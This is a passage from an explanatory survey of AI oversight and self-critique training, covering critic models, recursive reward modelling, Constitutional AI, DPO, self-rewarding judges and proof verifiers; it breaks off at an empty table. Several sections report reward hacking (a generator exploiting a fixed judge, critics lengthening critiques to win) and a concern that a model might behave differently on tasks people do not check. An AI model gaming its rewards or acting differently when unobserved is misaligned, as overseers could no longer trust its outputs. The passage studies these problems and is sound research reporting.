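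With a second method, in which Gemini split the question into parts and filled in most of the answers, raters' overall accuracy rose to 64.5%. But on the questions Gemini got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The raters' errors overlapped more with the model's, which a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed.

Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so the models' help may not explain the whole difference. The models in these comparisons suggested answers, whereas a critic looks for faults in an existing answer. Critiques might therefore do less to make people's errors resemble a model's, but a critic that shares its origins with the generator could easily miss the same flaws.

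### Recursive reward modelling

A good programmer with enough time and a way to run the code could judge most of the short programs in the CriticGPT experiments unaided. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) addresses work that people cannot judge alone, such as a change to a large corporate network or a gene introduced into an ecosystem. It proposes recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems trained on easier judgments help people with harder ones.

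A person first trains an agent A₁ on a task she can evaluate herself. A₁ then helps her evaluate the work of a second agent, A₂, and she uses the resulting ratings to train A₂. In general, agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the person train agent Aₖ.

One example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. A person would take far too long to read and assess a whole novel for every rating. Assistants could summarise the plot, trace how the characters develop and check the grammar, and their reports would help the person rate the novel. People can judge each of these smaller tasks well enough to train an assistant to do it.

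In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike describes the same idea as a series of levels. At level one, people can evaluate the work reliably by themselves. Writing a whole codebase belongs to level two, because people can judge it reliably only with the help of a bug-finder they trained at level one. But some bugs take a complicated test to demonstrate, and the test may have bugs of its own. The person then needs another assistant to check the test.

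Leike, Krueger and colleagues compare these levels to logical formulas. An unaided person can handle problems of the form

∃*x* φ(*x*)

where the agent proposes an answer *x* and she checks that it meets the condition φ. With one assistant, the form becomes

∃*x* ∀*y* φ(*x*, *y*)

For example, *x* could be a program and *y* any possible input, with φ stating that the program handles the input correctly. No rater can try every input, but an assistant can find the most damaging one for her to check. Each further assistant adds another "there is" or "for all". The comparison holds only if the assistant finds the worst input, because a bad program looks good when a weak assistant finds nothing wrong with it.

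The scheme also requires each assistant's task to be easier and narrower than the one it helps with. Together, the assistants must cover everything that matters, because the new agent may change any neglected aspect arbitrarily. For example, if nobody checks whether the novel's ending follows from its plot, training puts no pressure on the agent to write one that does.

The person also does a smaller share of the work at each level, and increasingly has to trust assistants whose work she can't check directly. Leike considers knowing when to trust them a central unsolved problem. One of his worries is that a system could recognise tasks beyond the level people are checking and behave differently on them.

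Errors might also build up. If each level were right 95% of the time and any mistake spoiled everything above it, a chain of five levels would be right only about 77% of the time. Leike, Krueger and colleagues leave open whether mistakes would build up this way or whether training could dampen them, for instance by having some agents look for others' mistakes. McAleese and colleagues call critique only the first step of recursive reward modelling. They don't know when a developer should add a second step, or whether critiques would work for it.

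### Critiques of critiques

A person who can't judge an answer might still judge an argument about it. Wen, Lou and colleagues tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) with 32 university graduates, most of whom had worked full time as data annotators. Some participants answered multiple-choice exam questions from scratch. Others read two of these solutions, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. At the next stage, participants read the two solutions and two critiques of them before answering.

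On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% for the first solutions to 82.5% for critiques and 90.6% for critiques of critiques. However, each critique of critiques requires work from five people (two solutions, two critiques and the final judgment). Wen and colleagues therefore also calculated majority votes that used about the same total effort. Voting among solutions reached 81.8% and voting among critiques reached 86.6%, so critiques of critiques were still four points more accurate than the better vote.

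On the other four tasks (English reading, Chinese reading, visual puzzles and civil-service reasoning questions), the critique of critiques beat the better of the two votes by at most 1.6 points, or one of the 64 questions in each task. Wen and colleagues also tried a third round of critique on two tasks, and it beat the best vote by 3.9 points in English reading and 2.6 in mathematics. Most of the improvement over a single solution therefore seems to come from having several people look at the question, and there is little evidence that the layered structure adds more.

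The experiments with AI output are closer to critic-assisted rating. Wen and colleagues chose harder questions, on which two Qwen language models did better than the participants, and left out those that a model always or never got right. On mathematics, participants scored 43.8% alone and the larger model scored 63.3%. Participants scored 68.8% when they read two of the model's solutions, and 70.3% when they also read two of its critiques. The participants and the model together did better than either did alone, although the gain over the model was small.

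Accuracy fell to 65.6% in the next round, when participants also read the model's critiques of its own critiques. This extra round lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations of subject and model and raised it in the other. A developer can't assume from these results that more layers of critique will keep making hard answers easier to judge.

### The missing end-to-end test

Wen and colleagues measured how well people judged, but did not train a model on the judgments. The CriticGPT experiments did not do so either. McAleese and colleagues say that an ideal evaluation would run RLHF with and without critiques for the raters, then compare the code that the two models write. They considered this too expensive, so they assumed that raters who catch more bugs produce data that trains a better model. They noted that consistent bias could make this assumption false.

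In 2024, OpenAI said it was starting to bring critics like CriticGPT into its labelling process. But as of October 2026, no one appears to have published the comparison with human raters.

Several studies have tested parts of the chain. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports that people liked models trained on AI labels about as much as models trained on human labels, but it did not test models trained on labels from people with AI help. *RLTHF* (2025) started with AI labels and added human labels for a selected 6 to 7% of cases. Models trained on this mixture beat those trained only on AI labels or only on human labels, but the people labeled the cases themselves and did not work from critiques.

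*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) comes closer to testing assisted rating, though it compares only reward models, not the models trained with them. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and two answers raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points, from 71.0. When the labellers also had guidelines, search engines and advanced language models, the gain was 3.2 points. The labellers worked on different data in each condition, but reward models trained on those datasets before people labelled them differed by no more than 0.6 points, so the help probably accounts for most of the larger gain. The comparison can't separate the effect of the language models from that of the search engines, and none of the tools was a trained critic.

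In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used critic-assisted judgments to train the final generator, with a weaker language model in place of the human rater. A Gemini model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A smaller Gemini model, which stayed fixed during training, judged whether each solution was correct. If a share *r* of the judge's votes favoured the solution, the generator received a reward of *r* and the critic received 1 − *r*.

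Without a critic, the generator learned to exploit the judge, and its rewards kept rising after its accuracy had started to fall. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the generator's accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% for a generator rewarded by an automatic answer checker, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the checker.

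This worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer critiques. Their critic was rewarded for convincing the judge, whereas CriticGPT learned mainly from contractors who had planted a bug and knew what a good critique should include. A developer who rewarded a critic for changing human raters' minds could have the same problem.

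It is also uncertain how well results with an AI judge apply to human raters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a difference between the two when they judge debates. If that difference also holds for single critiques, the experiment with the Gemini judge may underestimate how much critics can help people.

A fair test with human raters would give the assisted and unassisted groups the same number of paid hours, because reading critiques takes time that raters could spend on more answers. It would also judge the final models by something other than the raters, such as hidden software tests. If the critic had led raters to overlook a certain kind of bug, they would overlook it again in the final model's code, and the model trained with the critic would look better than it was.

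## How a model trains on its own critiques

Kenton and colleagues replaced the human rater with a separate language model that stayed fixed during training. Other methods take the judgments from the model being trained or a closely related one. Anthropic's 2022 version did this only for harmful content and still relied on people to judge which answers were helpful. By 2024, researchers at Meta needed only a few thousand human examples at the start, after which the model graded its own answers.

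### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant to turn down harmful requests without paying people to label harmful answers. They wanted this partly because raters had rewarded their previous assistant for evasive replies, so it often answered sensitive questions with "I can't answer that" and no explanation.

The process starts with a model that RLHF has made helpful but that will also help with harmful requests. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then receives a stock instruction to point out ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. It writes that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. After a second instruction to rewrite the answer, it advises the user against breaking in. The training example contains the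 original question and the new answer, but not the critique.

Each pair of instructions expresses a principle, and the list of principles is the "constitution". The researchers wrote 16 principles for this stage. For each prompt, the model critiqued and revised its response four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time.

Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the harmful prompts while trying to elicit harmful responses from earlier models, and a language model generated another 140,335. The researchers fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revisions from all four rounds. They mixed in the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary requests written by people, to keep the new model useful.

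Bai and colleagues read sample critiques from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, and found that they were often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. Large models did about as well when they revised the answer directly, without a critique, though small models benefited from writing one first. A large model may not need a critique to see what is wrong with recommending a hacking app. The file-access function is harder to fix, because the model has to know which line is faulty.

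The second stage follows RLHF, except that a model decides which answers are more harmful. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a harmful prompt. A second model, the feedback model, reads the prompt, both answers and a principle from a second set of 16, then picks one of the answers. One of these principles favours the less harmful answer, the one a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

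Training uses the probability that the feedback model gives each letter. If the model gives A 70% and B 30%, the label records 0.7 and 0.3. These soft labels worked much better than labels of 1 and 0, probably because the percentages were fairly accurate. In a variant, the feedback model reasoned in writing before it chose, and it then gave nearly every choice a probability near 100%. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so 99% became 60%.

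A preference model, or reward model, learned from 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The generator then trained with reinforcement learning, using the preference model's scores as the reward. No person labelled the training answers as harmful or harmless, but people supplied over 40% of the comparisons.

Crowdworkers who talked to the finished models found the one trained on AI labels less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels. Some of this advantage may come from a change in instructions. Anthropic told the crowdworkers in this test to prefer an answer that explains its objections over an evasive one. The AI labels were made under the same standard, but the human labels were collected earlier, under instructions that had probably led raters to favour evasion.

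Too much training against the preference model produced odd habits. Some versions were too harsh with users, or added reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to harmful prompts. The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. People still supervised the model, and they corrected it mainly by editing the short list of principles.

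### Direct preference optimization

Constitutional AI needs a preference model and a separate stage of reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither, because it trains the generator directly on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. Meta's self-rewarding experiments use DPO.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual aim of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the original model. Let π_ref(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the original model gives answer *y* to question *x*, and let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the reward for that answer. The model that strikes the best balance has these probabilities:

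`π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)`

A larger β keeps the model closer to the original. Z(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

`r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)`

For a given question, an answer has a high reward if the trained model is much more likely to give it than the original model was. The next step uses the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, in which the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers respond to the same question, so they share the same Z(*x*), and it cancels out of the difference. That leaves a loss that needs only the probabilities from two models:

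`L = −log σ( β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )`

Here π is the model in training, y_w is the winning answer and y_l is the losing one. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average of L over all the pairs.

At the start, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some training the winning answer has become twice as likely and the losing answer half as likely. With β = 0.1, the value Meta's researchers later used, the expression in brackets is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, and the loss has fallen only to 0.63. Training on this pair will therefore keep moving the model in the same direction for some time.

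Each update makes the winner more likely relative to the loser, and gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

The weighting can give wrong labels more influence than correct ones. Suppose a critic marks a prefix check as the winner and a correct version, which resolves symlinks first, as the loser. If the model has learned from other pairs to favour resolving symlinks, it ranks the two answers the other way round, so this false label gets more weight than a correct label that matches the model's ranking. The loss also ignores how much better the winner was, so it treats answers that a judge scored 5 and 1 the same as answers scored 4 and 3.7.

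### Self-rewarding models

DPO needs ranked pairs of answers, but any person or model can rank them. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used the same model to generate the answers and rank them, so the judge changed each time the generator did. In Constitutional AI, the feedback model stayed the same throughout.

Most of the human input comes at the start. The researchers took 3,200 questions with highly ranked answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset of conversations that people wrote and ranked, and used them to teach the model to follow instructions. They also made 1,630 examples of judging. The dataset had human rankings but no scores out of five or written reasons, so a model trained on the 3,200 questions and answers wrote these. The researchers kept its judgments when the scores put the answers in the same order as people had. They also threw out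 some of the judgments that gave a 4, because the model gave that score so often.

Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, a Meta model, on both sets produced the first model, M₁. Each later round has five steps:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new questions in the style of the existing ones.
2. The current model writes four answers to each question.
3. The current model scores every answer three times, and a program averages the scores.
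4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. DPO on these pairs produces the next model.

M₁ judged the 3,964 pairs that trained M₂, and M₂ judged the 6,942 pairs that trained M₃. Yuan and colleagues also tried training only on good examples, without the losing answers, but this did not help.

Under the scoring prompt, an answer can earn up to five points. The first is for relevance, the second for covering a substantial part of the question, and the third for usefully addressing its basic elements. The fourth is for a clear, well-organised answer written from an AI assistant's perspective, and the fifth is for an expert, engaging answer that suits the question perfectly. The model explains its score in up to 100 words and then gives the total.

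The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Before any training on judging examples, the model agreed with the human ranking of two answers 65.1% of the time with this prompt. It agreed only 26.6% of the time with another prompt, which described the five scores as a multiple-choice list of quality levels. (Random guessing would get 50%, so ties probably counted as errors.) The wording of the scoring prompt can therefore affect the training labels more than several rounds of training do.

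None of the five criteria measures correctness. A well-organised answer that explains a `startswith` check in a friendly tone could get five points, while a terse answer that resolves symlinks properly gets three. The model may write, as its reason, that the check looks thorough, but no one reads the reason, and DPO receives only the ranking. The next model is then more likely to write the `startswith` check and to use the friendly tone.

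The researchers measured the gains with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. They tested the model's judging separately, against human rankings kept out of training.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| M₂ | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
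| M₃ | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The win rate doubled in two rounds, but the answers more than doubled in length. AI judges tend to prefer longer answers, so some of the gain may reflect length. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and preferred the later models by a growing margin. GPT-4's bias as a judge is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, although people can favour long answers too, and the researchers were judging their own method.

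The model's judging improved much less. Training on 1,630 judging examples raised its agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training raised it to 81.7%. The evaluation set had only 541 examples, so the second round's gain, from 80.4% to 81.7%, could be chance. Neither round added new judging examples, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that the judge improved because the model had become better at following instructions in general.

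The later models did slightly worse on tests with definite answers. M₁ solved 60.3% of the school math problems in GSM8K, and M₃ solved 57.7%. Accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 35.5% to 31.9%. Yuan and colleagues describe most of these results as roughly unchanged and note that the training questions were mostly unrelated to these skills. They conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

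The process also used two other models. Llama 2-Chat generated the questions, and Anthropic's Claude 2 compared answers from successive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) to help decide when to stop each DPO run. Claude 2 provided an outside signal, but only for choosing among checkpoints already trained on the model's own labels.

### Judging the judgments

In Yuan and colleagues' method, DPO trains the model only to write answers, so any improvement in judging is a by-product. If the judge stops improving, the generator may keep learning to write whatever the judge scores highly. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role, the meta-judge, to train the judge as well. The same model writes the answers, scores them and decides which of its scores were better justified.

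The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a smaller Meta model that could already follow instructions, and fine-tuned it on the judging examples from the earlier study. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 questions and judged every answer 11 times with the same five-point prompt.

They also changed how they chose pairs, to stop answers from getting longer. Suppose the best answer to a question scores 4.8 and the worst 3.8. The developer sets a number ρ between 0 and 1, and with ρ = 0.4, every answer that scores at least 4.4 belongs to the top group. The shortest answer in that group becomes the winner, even if another scored higher. The loser is the longest answer in the bottom group, which here covers scores up to 4.2. With ρ = 0, the method goes back to picking the answers with the highest and lowest scores.

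To train the judge, a program picks the answer to each question whose 11 scores vary most. Suppose this is a `startswith` answer that got a 5 in one judgment, for its clear explanation, and a 3 in another, which mentioned the backup directory. The meta-judge reads both judgments and chooses the one that applied the five-point prompt more accurately. It does this for all 55 pairs of the 11 judgments, and sees each pair in both orders because models often favour whichever text comes first.

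An Elo calculation, like the one that ranks chess players, turns these results into a rating for each judgment. The highest-rated and lowest-rated judgments form a DPO pair, unless the preferred judgment is too long. DPO then trains the model on pairs of answers and pairs of judgments, so it learns which answers to write and which judgments to make.

After four rounds, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, corrected for answer length, had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%. Its answers stayed at around 2,000 characters. A model trained the same way but without the meta-judge reached 35.5%.

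The meta-judge probably helped, but it is unclear how much. After three rounds, the two models were almost level, at 35.5% and 34.9%. Nearly all of the four-point gap appeared in the fourth round, although the researchers had trained the judge only in the first two. On Arena-Hard, a test with more difficult questions, the final scores were 29.1% and 27.3%, each with an uncertainty of about 2 points.

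The judging examples also introduced a bias toward high scores. At first, the meta-judge preferred the judgment that gave the higher score 63% of the time, and after one round of training it did so 98% of the time. In the example, a meta-judge with this bias would almost always choose the judgment that gave the prefix check a 5. Over two rounds, the average score the judge gave rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. Scores bunched near the top distinguish poorly between good and bad answers.

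A meta-judge can correct one careless score among 11 judgments, but it will probably miss an error that all 11 share, because it is the same model as the judge and has no outside signal. A fourth role that judged the meta-judge would have the same limitation.

### Checkable tasks as an anchor

*Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a self-judging method in a large model that people use. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, and its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, released its weights. The company has since launched K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026). Much of K2's reinforcement learning relied instead on tasks that a program could check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and code with tests.

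Creative writing and open-ended questions have no such check. For these, K2 writes several answers, then acts as the critic, comparing them in pairs and ranking them against rubrics, or written criteria for a good answer. Some rubrics set out the values Moonshot wants in its assistant, and others aim to prevent reward hacking, where a model earns high scores without doing the task well. Moonshot's data team also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. The critic may weigh a rubric against its own judgment unless Moonshot has made that rubric mandatory. To prepare the critic to compare answers, Moonshot first trained it on a mix of public and in-house preference data.

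Rewards from both kinds of task feed into the same training rule. For each question, K2 writes a group of answers, and training reduces the average over the group of

`( r(x, y) − r̄(x) − τ log(π(y | x) / π_old(y | x)) )²`

where r̄(*x*) is the average reward in the group and π_old is the model that wrote the answers. The logarithm plays much the same part as in DPO, but this rule uses the size of each reward as well as the order. Suppose the average is 0.5 and the developer has set τ to 0.5. An answer with a reward of 0.8 brings the expression to zero when it becomes about 1.8 times as likely as before, and one with a reward of 0.2 does so at about 0.55 times. An answer with an average reward exerts no pull either way.

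K2's method differs from Meta's mainly in that it retrains the critic on the results of checkable tasks, which K2 keeps attempting while the generator trains. If K2 writes two versions of the file-access function and only one passes the tests, the critic can learn to rank that one higher. If the critic rated confident explanations too highly, it would be corrected whenever a confident answer failed. Because these corrections come from K2's latest attempts, they stay up to date as the generator changes.

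Moonshot expects this skill to carry over to tasks that no program can check. That seems plausible for some faults, since a critic that has learned to spot unsupported steps in a proof might also spot them in an essay. It is less plausible for qualities such as originality or tact, which don't affect whether code passes its tests. A critic could judge programs accurately and still consistently favor flowery poems. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* credits the method with broad gains, including in creative writing, but its benchmark results are for the finished model, and many other parts of the training could also have produced them.

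The report calls this process "closed-loop" critic refinement, but the loop is open to outside evidence from the answer keys and tests. It is closer to closed on creative tasks, where outside evidence reaches the generator only through what the critic has learned elsewhere. The same principle can also be used to train a separate verifier on problems with reference solutions.

Moonshot added some safeguards that don't depend on the critic. It set a maximum length for each type of task, and it cut off and penalized answers that exceeded the limit. This limits the growth in answer length seen in Yuan and colleagues' models. Moonshot also mixed hand-picked examples of good answers into training, partly so that the model would not forget what it had learned from them.

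In 2026, several other training methods used language models to score answers against rubrics. *Dr.Credit* (2026), which deals with agents that do research, gives the usual formula. A judge gives an answer a score *s* between 0 and 1 on each criterion, each criterion has a weight *w*, and the reward is the weighted average:

`reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)`

Suppose a report must use primary sources (weight 3), discuss contrary evidence (weight 2) and read clearly (weight 1). If the judge scores it 1, 0.5 and 1 on these criteria, the reward is (3 + 1 + 1) / 6, or about 0.83. The weights let people make sources count for more than style, which Yuan and colleagues' five-point prompt did not allow. But the judge still scores each criterion, so its mistakes affect the reward.

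*Thomson* (2026) breaks the judgment of a research report into smaller questions, such as whether each sentence is essential to the advice, supports it, or could be cut. A separate reward for factual accuracy is based on comparing claims with evidence and with one another. Unlike a general quality score, checking a claim against a source gives the judge evidence from outside the report.

*AgentOmnia* (2026) scores each attempt at a task with fixed rules, a rubric, or both, depending on what the task allows. The rubric scores come from a reward model that its developers test before training. Such a judge can be a different model from the one in training, but a separate judge can still give bad rewards. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), ordinary rubric training cut a small model's score on a medical consensus test from 54.1 to 26.0.

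### The human input that remains

These systems depend on people more than a count of new human judgments would show. Llama-3-8B-Instruct could already follow instructions when meta-rewarding began, and the Llama 2-Chat model that wrote the questions had learned from more than a million human annotations. People also wrote the scoring instructions, chose or collected many of the prompts, and decided how long to train.

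| Human input | Constitutional AI | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | 16 for critiques and 16 for comparisons | None | None | Values written into the core rubrics |
| Seed ratings | 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness | Human rankings behind 1,630 judging examples | The same source of judging examples | Public and in-house preference data |
| Rubrics | None apart from the principles | One five-point prompt | The same prompt, plus instructions for the meta-judge | Core rubrics, rubrics against reward hacking, and rubrics for particular instructions |
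| Checkable answers | None | None | None | Known answers, software tests and other automatic checks |
| Release decisions | Anthropic | The researchers | The researchers | Moonshot AI |

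## How a critic can be improved without human graders

Kimi K2's critic learns partly from tasks with known answers, but a known answer shows only whether a solution is right, not which step went wrong. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) gives the example of a sequence that begins 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 2,020, after which every term is the average of the 2,020 terms before it. A model asked for the limit, rounded down, answered 1,010, which is the plain average of the starting terms. The correct answer is 1,347, because the later starting terms are included in more of the averages and so count for more.

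A critic trained with the answer key gets full credit for rejecting the wrong answer 1,010, whatever reason it gives. If it incorrectly attributed the error to rounding, training would reinforce that explanation as strongly as the correct one. A generator that acted on the criticism would change the rounding and keep the faulty average.

People can grade critiques, as OpenAI's contractors did for CriticGPT, but this is slow, and for advanced mathematics it takes experts. Researchers have since trained critics with far fewer human grades, or none, but they needed other evidence of whether the critic was right.

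### Expert grades first, automatic labels later

The Chinese company DeepSeek wanted a verifier for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. Such proofs often have no final answer to compare with a key, and proof assistants such as Lean can check a proof with certainty only if it is written in a formal language. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore started with human grading. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and had mathematical experts score a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0.

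The verifier reads a proof, lists the problems it finds and gives a score s′. If the experts' score was s, the verifier earns

`R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|`

This reward ignores the list of problems. A verifier could correctly give a proof 0, invent the reason, and still earn full marks.

To close this gap, experts also graded the verifier's written analyses, and the researchers trained a "meta-verifier" on those grades. The meta-judge in meta-rewarding had no such expert grades to learn from. The meta-verifier checks whether the stated problems exist and whether they justify the score. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so an invented objection lowers the reward even when the score is right. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier also gave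 these quality grades, and the verifier had been trained to get high grades from it, so experts might have seen a smaller improvement.

The generator learns from the verifier's scores, and it also has to assess its own proof. Shao and colleagues added this because a generator that wrote and assessed a proof in one go tended to call it correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws. Its reward is

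`R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)`

provided that it keeps to the required format. If the proof deserves a 0 and the generator accurately explains why, it earns 0.24. If it claims that the same proof is perfect, it earns nothing.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and the experts needed longer to grade each proof. The researchers first gave the experts several of the verifier's analyses to work from. They then noticed that checking an objection is easier than finding one, and automated the checking too:

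1. The verifier analyses the proof *n* times.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, the model makes *m* separate checks of whether the problem is real, and the majority decides.
3. If at least *k* of the analyses with the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score. If no objection passes, it gets a 1. Any other proof is thrown out or sent to an expert.

Suppose *n* is 8 and *k* is 2. Six analyses approve a proof, and two give it 0 because it divides by a quantity that might be zero. If both objections pass the check, the label is 0, and if neither does, the label is 1. If only one passes, the proof gets no automatic label.

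In the last two training iterations, this procedure "replaced human annotation entirely". Shao and colleagues say only that quality checks showed the labels to align well with expert judgments, and give no sample size or rate of agreement.

Those numbers would be useful because automatic labels for proofs vary a lot in quality. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports human checks of labels made by a language model. People agreed with all 17 labels in a group of proofs from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, but with only 9 of 18 in a group from olympiad problems.

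DeepSeek's procedure also has a predictable weakness. If all *n* analyses miss a flaw in a proof, the proof gets a 1, and the next verifier learns to approve proofs like it. The generator may miss the same flaws, since its training in each iteration starts from the verifier's weights.

Experts graded the final proofs. For the hardest problems, the model started with 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. The model could hardly have done this well with a verifier that often approved bad proofs. But these results don't show how much the last two iterations contributed, or whether the automatic labels would stay accurate over ten more iterations.

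Existing grades can also be put to more use than they were at DeepSeek. If experts have accepted a proof, any serious objection to it must be false, so nobody has to grade the objection. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a training set with 903 such objections. The set also contains 784 objections to flawed proofs, which count as real only if they are judged substantial in at least three of five validation votes. Reference answers and grading guidelines help to propose and screen these objections, but the model in training is given only the problem, the solution and the objection.

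### Learning from a copy that has seen the solution

Wu and Raghunathan use reference solutions to teach the critic what to write. They observed that a model often can't find an error by itself but can find it with a correct solution to compare against. In self-trained verification, one copy of the model therefore acts as a teacher. It reads the problem *x*, the attempt *y* and the reference solution *y\**, then writes a critique. The student is the same model without the reference, and it learns to write what the teacher would have written:

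`L_OPD = average of D( V_student(· | x, y) ‖ V_teacher(· | x, y, y*) )`

Here D measures how far apart the two copies' probabilities are for the words of the critique, and it is zero when they match exactly. A second term, L_RL, rewards the student for a correct verdict, and λ sets how much that counts:

`L = L_OPD + λ × L_RL`

In the sequence problem, the teacher is given a solution that reaches 1,347, so it can identify taking the plain average as the mistake. The student has to make the same criticism from the attempt alone. The untrained model had accepted the answer 1,010. After training, the student rejected that answer and identified the plain average as the mistake.

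During training, the student writes its own critiques, and the teacher's probabilities show what this better-informed copy would probably have written at each point. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's critiques instead brought no gain. Wu and Raghunathan's explanation is that a student trained this way learns to continue the teacher's sentences, but in use it has to continue its own, and it does badly once they diverge from the teacher's.

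In the test, the generator answered a problem, the critic accepted the answer or commented on it, and the generator revised, for up to 20 rounds. Both models were Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The "hard" test set held about 150 competition problems that Qwen3-8B had solved at least once in 32 attempts, but less than a fifth of the time. With the trained critic, the generator scored 27.4%. Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large, scored 17.8% without a critic.

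This comparison favors the small model, which could revise its answer up to 20 times while the large one could not revise at all. With an *untrained* critic, the small model reached 20.6%, so training the critic added about seven percentage points, still a substantial gain on problems this hard. With a trained critic of only 4 billion parameters, the small model did nearly as well, at 26.4%.

Some of the gain came from better verdicts and some from better comments. To isolate the effect of the comments, the researchers told the generator truthfully whether each answer was correct and varied only the comments. The untrained critic's comments added 5.2 points over a bare statement that the answer seemed wrong, and the trained critic's added another 3.2.

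Even so, some of the trained critic's comments make little sense. In one example that Wu and Raghunathan chose to show its improvement, the critic marks a student's elapsed time of 140 hours as wrong, then gives the correct time as 140 hours. The critic was right to reject the answer, and the generator may benefit just from being prompted to recheck its work, but the explanation would mislead a person who relied on it.

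Wu and Raghunathan also tried DeepSeek's approach with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the meta-verifier, but it had little effect. The test wasn't quite fair, because GPT-5.2 replaced a meta-verifier that DeepSeek had trained on expert grades.

The outside signal here is the reference solution, so someone has to solve each problem, but no one has to grade critiques. The method should work best where correct solutions look alike. If a problem has several good solutions, the teacher might fault an attempt just because it differs from the reference, and the student would learn to do the same. The method can't be used on unsolved problems, because they have no reference solution. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need one. A verifier judges each step by its own reasoning, but nothing in the labelling corrects the verifier when that reasoning is wrong.

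### Putting the critic into the generator's training

The trained critic can also help train the generator. Wu and Raghunathan started with a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning, where it answers a problem once and earns a reward if the answer is correct. They then trained it in a loop where it answered, received the critic's comments, and revised its answer. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. The critic's weights stayed fixed.

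On the hard problems, the generator's accuracy on its first attempt rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, without the critic at test time. The same amount of extra training without the critic brought no improvement. The gain is a little surprising, because the generator was rewarded only for its last answer and could have learned to produce poor first attempts and rely on the critic to improve them. Wu and Raghunathan suggest that the generator learns more general reasoning skills from the critic's comments. It may also help that the generator can earn a reward by revising its answer to a problem it almost never solves on the first try. Ordinary training would have given it almost nothing to learn from on such a problem.

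They also tested how much the reference solutions contributed. These results combine the hard problems with a harder set that the original model had never solved in 32 attempts:

| How the generator was trained | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
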